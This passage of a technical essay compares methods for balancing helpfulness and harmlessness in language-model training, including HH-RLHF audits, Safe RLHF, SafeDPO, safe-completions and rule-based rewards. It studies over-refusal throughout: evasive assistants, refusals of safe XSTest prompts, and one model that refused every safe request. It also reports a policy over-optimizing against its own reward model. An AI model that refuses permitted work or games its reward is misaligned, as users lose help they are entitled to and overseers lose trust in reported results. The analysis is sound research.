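The fix probably had a drawback. During reinforcement learning, the researchers tracked how often the final model's policy gave more probability to the better reply in a held-out pair. This rate did not improve on harmlessness pairs, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason. The later model also kept some of the old caution. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it apologised and replied that it had no criteria for deciding.

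### Could a weight have supplied what was missing?

Suppose a harmful request has three possible replies: instructions, a bare refusal, and a refusal with an explanation. If the training pairs only compare instructions with bare refusals, the Bradley-Terry loss has a term for the gap between those two scores but no term for the explained refusal. A loss weight of ten makes the existing term ten times larger without adding the missing one. The score of the explained refusal therefore depends on how the network generalizes from other data.

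That inference could turn out well. Helpfulness comparisons favour replies that engage with the user, so more weight on helpfulness might rank explained refusals above bare ones. But it would also raise the ranking of the instructions, and a developer adjusting only that weight cannot get the first effect without the second.

Chehbouni and colleagues measured how little good material there was. They read about 4,200 of the replies that count as preferred in the harmlessness data, a tenth of the total:

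| What the preferred reply was like | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition, or failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: preferred only because the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

The auditors labelled the conversations themselves and read each one once, so the exact shares are uncertain. A reward model can still learn from the poor pairs which of two bad replies is worse. But tripling the loss weight strengthens a preference for gibberish over insults as much as it strengthens any preference for good refusals, and the share of acceptable replies remains 11.8%.

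The auditors also trained three older models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) on the data, using SFT on the preferred replies followed by DPO. They tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. Models trained only on the helpfulness half refused almost nothing, while those trained on the full data refused 44–63% of the unsafe prompts and 16–34% of the safe ones. The auditors detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that can also count apologies for not understanding a prompt. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's replies after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness half.

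Changing the data can at least target a particular fault. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" occur more often in the harmlessness half, and the auditors suspected that models were learning to treat them as signs of danger. They removed every comparison whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms and trained again. A single weight on the whole harmlessness half could not have singled out those comparisons. The GPT-2 model's over-refusal rate fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%. OPT changed in the same direction but by less, and Pythia's over-refusal rate rose slightly.

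Weighting each pair of replies by the strength of the preference or the severity of the provocation would have put more information into the loss. Anthropic's crowdworkers recorded how strongly they preferred one reply, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. As Chehbouni and colleagues point out, a provocation about alphabet soup therefore counts as much as one about violent crime. But these weights would not have added any well-explained refusals to the data.

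Anthropic next made new training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote that the earlier assistant was evasive because their crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. In the new method, a model answered harmful prompts, criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of replies, judging each pair by one of 16 principles, which produced 182,831 harmlessness labels without human annotators. Helpfulness labels still came from humans, and the researchers trained the reward model on both sets.

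The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". All the reinforcement learning runs in the paper, including those based on human harmlessness labels, used the same prompts, so the share of helpfulness prompts cannot explain the difference. But the starting model, the replies under comparison and the source of the labels all changed together, and the result does not show how much each contributed. The judges were also now instructed to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless, which lowered the older assistant's scores.

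Too much training on the new data made the model add phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. When the labelling model reasoned step by step, it was nearly certain of every choice, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. The researchers therefore limited its stated confidence to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means that no label implies a reward gap larger than 0.41. This changed only the labels, but the effect resembled that of lowering a reward weight.

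### The same data in 2026

Tanwar and Atanasova returned to HH-RLHF to study what happens inside a reward model that learns both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained helpfulness-only, harmlessness-only and mixed reward models from each of six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 54 reward models, and tested these on public reward-model benchmarks.

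Their main measure is retention. Among the test items that at least one of the single-value models judges correctly, retention is the share that the mixed model also judges correctly. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. They take this as a sign that the two values interfere with each other.

Those averages sound worse than they are. The single-value models often give opposite verdicts, and on a test with two options one of them must then be right. Together they cover nearly every item on some tests, which no single model could match. On a two-option test, a mixed model that guessed at random would keep about half. The XSTest pairs show the problem with the measure:

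| Reward model trained on | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

Each single-value model gives nearly the same verdict whatever the prompt, and only the mixed model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. The mixed model scores lower in each column than the single-value model for that column, but it averages 75% across the two, compared with 51% and 52% for the single-value models.

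Retention was lowest, at about 0.24, on some adversarial tests in which the wrong reply looks better than the right one. On these tests, the mixed model made the same mistakes as the helpfulness-only model, while the harmlessness-only model did well. The harmlessness-only model may simply have learned to score polished replies lower, since it also picked the worse reply in 82% of the easiest instruction-following pairs. Tanwar and Atanasova instead credit harmlessness training with making the model more robust.

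The second half of the study looks at individual neurons. For each value, the researchers selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that value's data. The helpfulness and harmlessness selections overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random selections from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one value lowered it by at most 1.2 points. An overlap of that size makes the shared group about twice as large as either value-specific group, which explains some of the difference but not most of it.

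The researchers tested whether the shared neurons carry compatible signals by copying activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness-only model and then from the harmlessness-only one. They scored each test +1 if both sets of activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, while randomly chosen neurons averaged +0.38. The two kinds of training had given the same neurons conflicting roles, at least for refusals. On helpfulness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.04, which is hardly evidence of conflict.

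The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of Anthropic's largest in 2022, and within the SmolLM2 family the accuracy lost by mixing shrank quickly as the models grew. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the mixed model was about 6 points less accurate than the average of the two specialists at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend, with gaps of 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from smallest to largest. The SmolLM2 figures fit what Bai and colleagues found, but it remains unclear whether the neuron-level conflict matters in a large reward model. Some of the conflict may also come from HH-RLHF itself, where the preferred reply to a harmful request often isn't a proper reply.

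## Fixed weights, an adaptive penalty and a product of scores

Anthropic's 2022 reward models gave each reply one score for helpfulness and harm together. Later methods score them separately, and their formulas for combining the scores differ in whether helpfulness can make up for a serious violation.

### Separate labels for separate scores

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful replies to about half of the test prompts. Annotators marked each reply as safe or harmful after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, financial crime and invasion of privacy. They then compared replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a refusal could be judged less helpful but more harmless than another reply.

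The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels trained a cost model, $C$, which gives more harmful replies higher scores. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a limit such as "cost below zero" would mean nothing. The safety labels fix the zero point through two extra terms in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

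The more harmful reply of the pair is $y_h$, and the less harmful one is $y_l$. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for a reply that annotators marked harmful and $-1$ for one they marked safe, so the extra terms push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. The first cost model gave the correct sign to 96% of test replies, and the two later ones did so for about 85%.

Labelling the values separately also made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of harmlessness comparisons. When the researchers asked for one overall preference instead, the annotators agreed with each other on 61.7% of comparisons, and their agreement with the researchers fell from at least 90% to below 80%. This is probably because annotators giving a single label must each decide for themselves how much harm a useful reply may do.

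### A penalty that adjusts during training

Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful policy whose every reply had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta) \le 0, \qquad J_R = \mathbb{E}[R], \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C] + d.$$

The developer chooses $d$. The average cost must be at most 0 when $d = 0$ and at most −3 when $d = 3$.

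To enforce the limit, training rewards the policy with $R - \lambda C$. This looks like the weighted sum in the worked example, but $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the training process adjusts as it goes. Leaving out the KL penalty and a term for imitating Alpaca's original training examples, each step updates the policy and then the multiplier:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda_k}\,\nabla_\theta\big[J_R(\theta_k) - \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)\big], \qquad \ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k).$$

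Here $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes, and a moving average of recent costs stands in for $J_C$. The first round of training used $\alpha = 0.01$, $d = 0$ and a starting $\lambda$ of 1. From that start, an average cost of 2 raises $\ln\lambda$ by 0.02, which brings $\lambda$ to 1.02, while an average cost of −4 lowers $\lambda$ to 0.96. The penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks when the policy is below it. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. Because the step in $\ln\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda$, a small $\lambda$ grows slowly. At $\lambda = 0.1$, an average cost of 2 raises it by only 0.2%.

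Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ makes the weights on helpfulness and harm add up to one. They are equal when $\lambda$ is 1, and harm has four fifths of the total when $\lambda$ is 4. The KL penalty's weight is fixed, so as $\lambda$ rises, weight shifts from helpfulness to harm without making the reward stronger relative to the KL penalty.

In the worked example, with its three replies to the car-thief request and $\beta = 0.2$, suppose the developer limits average harm to 0.2. The multiplier then settles at about 1.63, and the policy gives the full answer 7% of the time, the partial answer 73% and the refusal 20%. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1.63 from the start would have produced the same policy. Once training has converged, a Lagrange multiplier is therefore equivalent to a fixed weight, but the developer does not have to guess its value. Instead, the developer states how much harm is acceptable on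 average, which may be easier than stating how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. The method still relies on a weighted sum, so if no fixed weight would make a partial answer the preferred reply, this method will not either.

A limit on the average cost lets safe replies offset harmful ones. Nine replies with a cost of −3 each and one with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero.

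An adaptive penalty also makes the reward weight depend on the mix of training prompts. Suppose the developer adds one harmless look-alike for every car-thief prompt, and the model can tell the two apart perfectly. No reply to the look-alike does any harm, so average harm on the car-thief prompt can rise to 0.4 before the overall average reaches 0.2. The multiplier falls to about 0.98, and full answers to the car-thief prompt rise from 7% to 36%. With a fixed weight, adding the look-alikes would not have changed how such a model answers the car-thief prompt.

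### Seven fixed weights

For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's replies with Alpaca's for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below raised helpfulness but lowered harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the adaptive penalty still did better.

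This is surprising, because some fixed weight ought to match the adaptive one if both runs converge. The best weight may have fallen between two of the values tested, such as 2 and 5. The path of $\lambda$ may also matter when training stops before converging, since a penalty that rises early and falls later takes the policy through different replies than a constant one does. Another possible cause is that the formula for the fixed-weight runs doesn't divide by $1 + \lambda$. If those runs used the formula as written, a weight of 100 would have made the KL penalty negligible. The experiment shows that the adaptive penalty was a better training procedure than these seven alternatives, but it is weaker evidence that it can reach trade-offs that a well-chosen fixed weight cannot.

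Another test replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only to label replies safe or unsafe, and harmlessness improved much less. The comparisons between replies evidently gave the policy information about degrees of harm that these labels lacked.

### What changed over three rounds

Dai and colleagues repeated the whole process three times. Annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

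The formula was only one of many things that separated the final model from Alpaca:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average cost allowed | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight on imitating Alpaca's training examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved, as a share of all prompts | 66% | 31% | 17% |
| Safety prompts already solved | 7% | 30% | 45% |
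| New prompts from attacks on the model | 0% | 9% | 11% |

In every round the team also sampled new replies, collected new labels and retrained both scoring models. The KL penalty measured distance from the previous round's policy, so three rounds allowed the model to move further from Alpaca than one round would have. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses to the training set, except for a tenth that they kept for the evaluation. The evaluation therefore included the same kinds of attack that later rounds had trained on.

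The changing prompts also affected the penalty, because prompts that the model already handles safely lower the average cost and let $\lambda$ fall. The stricter limit of −3 pushes $\lambda$ back up. Better labels, harder prompts, the stricter limit and the adaptive formula together produced the drop to 2.45%.

A narrower experiment reused the replies from the first round, collected one overall preference for each pair and ran ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This experiment still changed both the labels and the formula, because without separate labels there is no cost model for a limit to apply to. None of these tests measured over-refusal.

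### SafeDPO rearranges the pairs

Training can also use the separate labels without a cost model. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict rule, relaxed by Dai and colleagues, that the policy must never give a harmful reply. It expresses this rule as a reward of $r$ for a safe reply and minus infinity for a harmful one.

In the worked example, suppose that replies with a harm score above 0.3 count as harmful and that $r$ is the helpfulness score. The optimal policy then never gives the full answer, gives the partial answer 95% of the time and refuses 5% of the time. The example's filter also removed the full answer, but it left a 60/40 split between the other two replies because it ignored their helpfulness.

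SafeDPO approaches this policy by editing the preference pairs. Each pair starts with a label for the more helpful reply and a safety label for both replies:

| More helpful reply | Less helpful reply | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or harmful | Keep it |
| Harmful | Safe | Swap the labels, so that the safe reply wins |
| Harmful | Harmful | Discard it |

The developer then runs DPO on the edited pairs, without needing a reward model or a cost model. If the car-thief data contain a pair in which annotators found the full answer more helpful than a refusal, the refusal is now marked as preferred. A pair in which they preferred the partial answer to a refusal is unchanged. The safety label has only two values, so a reply that is barely unsafe is treated the same as the most dangerous one. The annotators' guidelines set the threshold between safe and unsafe, and changing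 it means relabelling the replies.

Kim and colleagues also added an optional margin $\Delta$ to the loss. For a pair with one safe and one harmful reply, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(m - \Delta),$$

where $m$ is the quantity inside the brackets of the DPO loss, which measures how far the policy has come to favour the winning reply. With $\Delta = 0$, the pull toward the safe reply weakens as soon as $m$ rises above zero. With $\Delta = 10$ it stays near full strength until $m$ approaches 10. They prove that the margin leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because that policy already gives harmful replies zero probability. Real training stops before reaching the optimum, so the margin can still matter, and a value of 50 made the model less helpful. Their main experiments used 10, which means they changed the loss as well as the data. With a margin of zero, when only the pairs differed from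 ordinary DPO, the method still removed most harmful replies.

### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues trained both methods from the same fine-tuned version of Alpaca-7B, on about 27,000 pairs that the Peking University group had published. Five annotators then judged two replies from each model to each of 100 test questions:

| | Safe replies | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0% | 86.8% |
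| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

With 200 replies per model, a gap of one percentage point is about two replies, so the two methods tied. The starting model scored high on helpfulness partly because annotators were told to ignore safety when judging it, which favors a model that answers dangerous questions fully.

XSTest, with its safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, revealed a difference. GPT-5.1 graded the replies and counted partial refusals of safe prompts as over-refusals:

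| Training method | Over-refusal | Harmless replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without pairs whose winner is harmful | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful replies to the 200 unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. But SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, and Safe RLHF refused only 8. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's caution to the strict rule, and the margin may also contribute.

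The second row of the table shows why filtering was too weak. The filter discards pairs in which the more helpful reply is harmful, which are the pairs where the two values conflict. SafeDPO instead marks the safe reply in those pairs as the preferred one. On the main test set, a cost model classified 97% of SafeDPO's replies as harmless, compared with 51% after filtering. The filtered model kept far more of the helpfulness produced by DPO on helpfulness labels, scoring 9.0 out of 10 compared with SafeDPO's 4.9.

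Adding a margin alone considerably improved some of the other versions. With a margin of 10, DPO on harmlessness labels gave 94% harmless replies, up from 77%, and its helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 3.4. SafeDPO still did better on both measures, but the gap was smaller than the paper's summary of the margin as insufficient might suggest.

Kim and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF had overfitted to its own scoring models. When they graded replies with a reward model almost identical to the one used to train Safe RLHF, it scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. Independent graders found no such lead. This is the over-optimization that Lambert describes. SafeDPO avoids this form of it because it has no separate scorer to exploit, but errors in the safety labels still go directly into its training data.

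The Safe RLHF model in the SafeDPO paper was a new one, trained for the comparison with a reduced batch size on a fixed dataset. It did not go through the rounds of attacks and new labels that produced the 2.45% result. Safe RLHF also sampled new replies during training and SafeDPO did not, so comparing the two complete methods cannot isolate the effect of rearranging the pairs.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

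OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$ to get the reward, $r = h \cdot s$. Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply that fully complies with the written policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and minor violations fall in between.

Suppose a user asks for step-by-step instructions for stealing a particular car, which the policy forbids. With invented scores, the product and two weighted sums compare as follows:

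| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | Product | $0.5h + 0.5s$ | $0.8h + 0.2s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

With equal weights, the weighted sum ranks the informative refusal first, but the instructions score almost as well as a bare refusal. The instructions rank first once the weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.71. If the scores are multiplied instead, the instructions score zero.

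The informative refusal scores well because Yuan and colleagues count two kinds of helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how fully the reply does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a safe alternative. The helpfulness score is high if either kind is high. If only direct helpfulness counted, the informative refusal might also score 0.1, and training would not reward the explanation. Anthropic's researchers had wanted this kind of reply in 2022, but their harmlessness data contained few examples of it, whereas OpenAI wrote the preference into the reward.

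The product does not rule out every violation. A reply with a minor violation might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. Its product is 0.63, slightly more than the informative refusal's 0.60. The reason is easier to see in logarithms:

$$\log r = \log h + \log s.$$

Multiplying the scores ranks responses the same way as adding their logarithms with equal weights, so a 10% loss of safety needs an 11% gain in helpfulness to make up for it. The developer has no explicit weight to adjust and sets the trade-off through the grading scale. If the grader gives the same minor violation a safety score of 0.6, the product falls to 0.54 and the informative refusal scores higher.

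A reward of zero is also only a mild punishment when a bare refusal earns 0.1. Suppose the starting model gives the instructions 50% of the time, an informative refusal 1% of the time and a bare refusal 49% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy still gives the instructions 33% of the time. If the starting model instead gives informative refusals 30% of the time and bare refusals 20% of the time, the optimal policy gives the instructions 7% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce both figures, but the product of scores works better when the starting model already gives good refusals.

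OpenAI's fine-tuning examples supplied such replies. A reasoning model received each prompt with the relevant policy and chose between answering directly, giving safe high-level guidance, and refusing while suggesting alternatives. The older method had allowed only compliance or refusal. The training example left the policy out of the prompt but kept the model's reasoning about it, so the trained model would learn to apply the policy from memory. OpenAI had also revised its policy on illicit behaviour. The fine-tuning examples and the safety score both depend on the written policy, so revising it changes both the data and the reward.

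### The controlled pair, and o3 against GPT-5

To test the new approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. One learned to comply or refuse, and the other learned safe-completions. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data. The team also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in much more than their safety training.

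Outside reviewers compared replies to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. They did not see OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Replies rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

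The remaining comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved helpfulness a lot and safety a little. It also led to a third fewer replies with the lowest safety rating. GPT-5 Thinking gave half as many of these replies as o3.

The gap in helpfulness wins is almost the same in both pairs, at 23 and 24 percentage points. Safety training may therefore account for most of GPT-5's advantage in helpfulness on these prompts, although the production comparison alone could not show that. The controlled pair does not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the fine-tuning examples changed along with the reward. Separating the two effects would require one model trained on the new examples with the old reward, and another trained on the old examples with the new reward.

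A wider test used automatic graders on about 9,000 prompts, with four replies per prompt. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose by more than one point on the scale from 1 to 4 for malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign and ambiguous ones. Much of the large gain follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3. A model that replaces bare refusals with informative ones must score higher, even if it answers no more of what users asked. The reviewers' preference for the new model is better evidence that the change was useful.

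Safety improved on ambiguous prompts and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. The new model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

They also graded how much harm each unsafe reply could do. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. A graded safety score should make failures milder, because it gives the model a reason to leave out the worst details even when it misjudges what is safe to answer. A reward for correctly complying or refusing gives it no such reason once it has decided to comply.

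### Safe-completions in 2026

The term is still used, but now mainly for a measurement. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety metric is the safe completion rate, the share of replies and actions that the company's policies allow, measured on difficult examples drawn from real use. The card plots this rate against helpfulness on legitimate requests, and GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both. We can't tell from the metric's name which reward formula was used to train the model, so the result is not evidence for using a product of scores. OpenAI's October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps the same category.

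The trade-off also depends more on the user than it did in 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of ambiguous requests from users its systems flag as high risk, and it applies stricter thresholds to users under 18. In a product of scores, this means the same reply can have a lower safety score for one user than for another.

The balance can also shift between versions of a model. SecureBio, an outside testing group, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early variant with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests on one test of biological misuse. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

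## OpenAI's comparison of written reward rules with human safety data

Before safe-completions, OpenAI scored its models' replies against written rules. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* dates the practice to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) compares it with training on safety labels from human annotators. This is the closest published comparison between designing a reward and collecting data. It is now out of date, since the models are several generations old and OpenAI has changed both its method and its refusal policy.

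### From written rules to a reward

The method starts from a policy that assigns each request a type of reply. In the experiment, the policy required the model to answer requests for malware with a brief apology and a statement that it can't help (a hard refusal). If a user talked of self-harm, the model had to acknowledge the user's feelings without giving methods (a soft refusal). It had to comply with all other requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text.

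The researchers broke this policy into 21 true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user, includes disallowed content or fully answers the request. They then wrote rules for which statements should be true of each type of reply. When a hard refusal is called for, the ideal reply apologises, declines and adds nothing else. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a reply with disallowed content ranks last.

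A grader model reads the prompt, the reply and one statement, and outputs yes or no. The method uses the grader's probability of "yes" rather than the answer itself. To tune the grader's instructions, the researchers labelled 518 replies by hand, and the method needed no other human safety labels. The largest grader agreed with those labels 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. The largest was right only 83% of the time about whether a reply fully answered the request.

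Each probability becomes a feature $\phi_i$ with a weight $w_i$. The weighted sum is added to the reward from a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

The features also include the probability that the reply belongs to each of five overall classes, from ideal to disallowed. There are 18 to 23 features in total, depending on the type of request.

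In the main experiments, the researchers did not choose the weights themselves. For each of about 6,700 safety prompts, a model wrote four replies of differing quality, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the disallowed content. The rules determine how these replies should rank. For every pair in which $y_a$ should beat $y_b$, the fitting procedure minimises a hinge loss:

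$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a) + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)\big).$$

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. Suppose a user asks for malware and only two features matter. With invented numbers, and a weight of −2 on judgmental language, the totals for two possible weights on disallowed content are:

| Reply | $R_{\text{help}}$ | Probability of disallowed content | Probability of judgmental language | Total at −4 | Total at −4.5 |
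|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −1.28 | −1.29 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −1.90 | −2.38 |

A weight of −4 puts the replies in the right order, but the judgmental refusal scores only 0.62 above the malware, which leaves a loss of 0.38. At −4.5 every gap is at least one point and the loss is zero, so the fit stops there, whereas a fit that used the Bradley-Terry loss would continue. The rules therefore change the total reward about as much as the ranking requires, and the helpfulness reward still determines the order of replies that the rules score equally.

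The developer therefore specifies how replies should be ranked, and the fitting procedure calculates how large the penalty for a violation must be relative to the reward for helpfulness. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts of each type are enough. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the ideal replies before reinforcement learning, so the full method changes the training data as well as the reward.

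### The results against human labels

For the human-data baseline, OpenAI gave the same safety prompts to annotators who had worked with similar policies for months. The annotators sampled four replies to each prompt, rated them from 1 to 7 and wrote an ideal reply. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and the helpfulness comparisons, and added the ideal replies to the SFT data. The safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's data and 3% of the SFT data. OpenAI trained a third model on helpfulness data alone.

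Researchers on the team then compared replies from the three models without knowing which model had written which. They judged that 283 of the prompts deserved an answer and 70 deserved a hard refusal:

| Training | Safe replies | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

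The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is high only if both are high. The rule-trained model has the highest F1 score. The human-data model scores lower than even the model with no safety training, although it is the only one that gave no unsafe replies.

Mu and colleagues calculate the safe-reply rate over all prompts, four-fifths of which were safe to answer. The helpfulness-only model's rate of 93.6% means it gave about 22 unsafe replies. If both models' unsafe replies all came from the 70 prompts that deserved a refusal, the helpfulness-only model failed on about a third of those prompts and the rule-trained model on about one in seven.

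Using F1 also involves a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. The human-data model refused about 43 safe requests, while the rule-trained model refused about 8 and gave about 10 unsafe replies. A developer who considers an unsafe reply more than about three and a half times as bad as an over-refusal should prefer the human-data model on this set of prompts, and that ratio is modest for replies about malware or weapons.

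The ranking also depends on the test. The human-data model answered 95.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest, while the rule-trained and helpfulness-only models each answered 99.5%. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 99.8% of the human-data model's replies were safe, compared with 96.0% for the rule-trained model and 69.3% for the helpfulness-only model. Applying the F1 formula to these two results leaves the human-data and rule-trained models nearly tied, at 97.6 and 97.7, and gives the helpfulness-only model 81.7.

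The human evaluation used 198 of the same XSTest prompts. If the human-data model did about as well on them in this evaluation, most of its 43 over-refusals came from the other 85 safe prompts. Those were real requests that a moderation model had flagged but the researchers considered fine to answer. The human-data model was therefore probably overcautious mainly on borderline prompts from real users.

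### The model that refused everything

The human-data model in these results was the team's second attempt. The first model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation, so it also got a perfect safety score.

The cause was that the comparisons included too few refusals marked as bad. On prompts that should be refused, the annotators rated a good refusal highest. On prompts that should be answered, they were supposed to collect varied replies, but the instructions did not say how often these should include a refusal. Only about a third of the safe prompts had a refusal marked as bad. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers. A policy that refused everything earned high rewards on the unsafe prompts and lost very little on the safe ones.

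The helpfulness data made up 99% of the reward model's training set but did not prevent this, because they contained no requests for unsafe content and probably few comparisons in which a refusal lost to an answer on a sensitive subject. OpenAI's failure arose because such comparisons were too rare within the safety data, not because of the overall proportion of safety data, so it does not contradict Anthropic's finding that large reward models tolerate a wide range of mixes. A larger loss weight on the safety data would have strengthened the same imbalance.

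To repair the data, the researchers wrote about 50 stock refusals. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal replies with one of these refusals, so that the training data always included a refusal ranked below a better reply. The reward model trained on the corrected data clearly separated answers from over-refusals, and the policy trained with it answered 84.7% of safe requests in the human evaluation.

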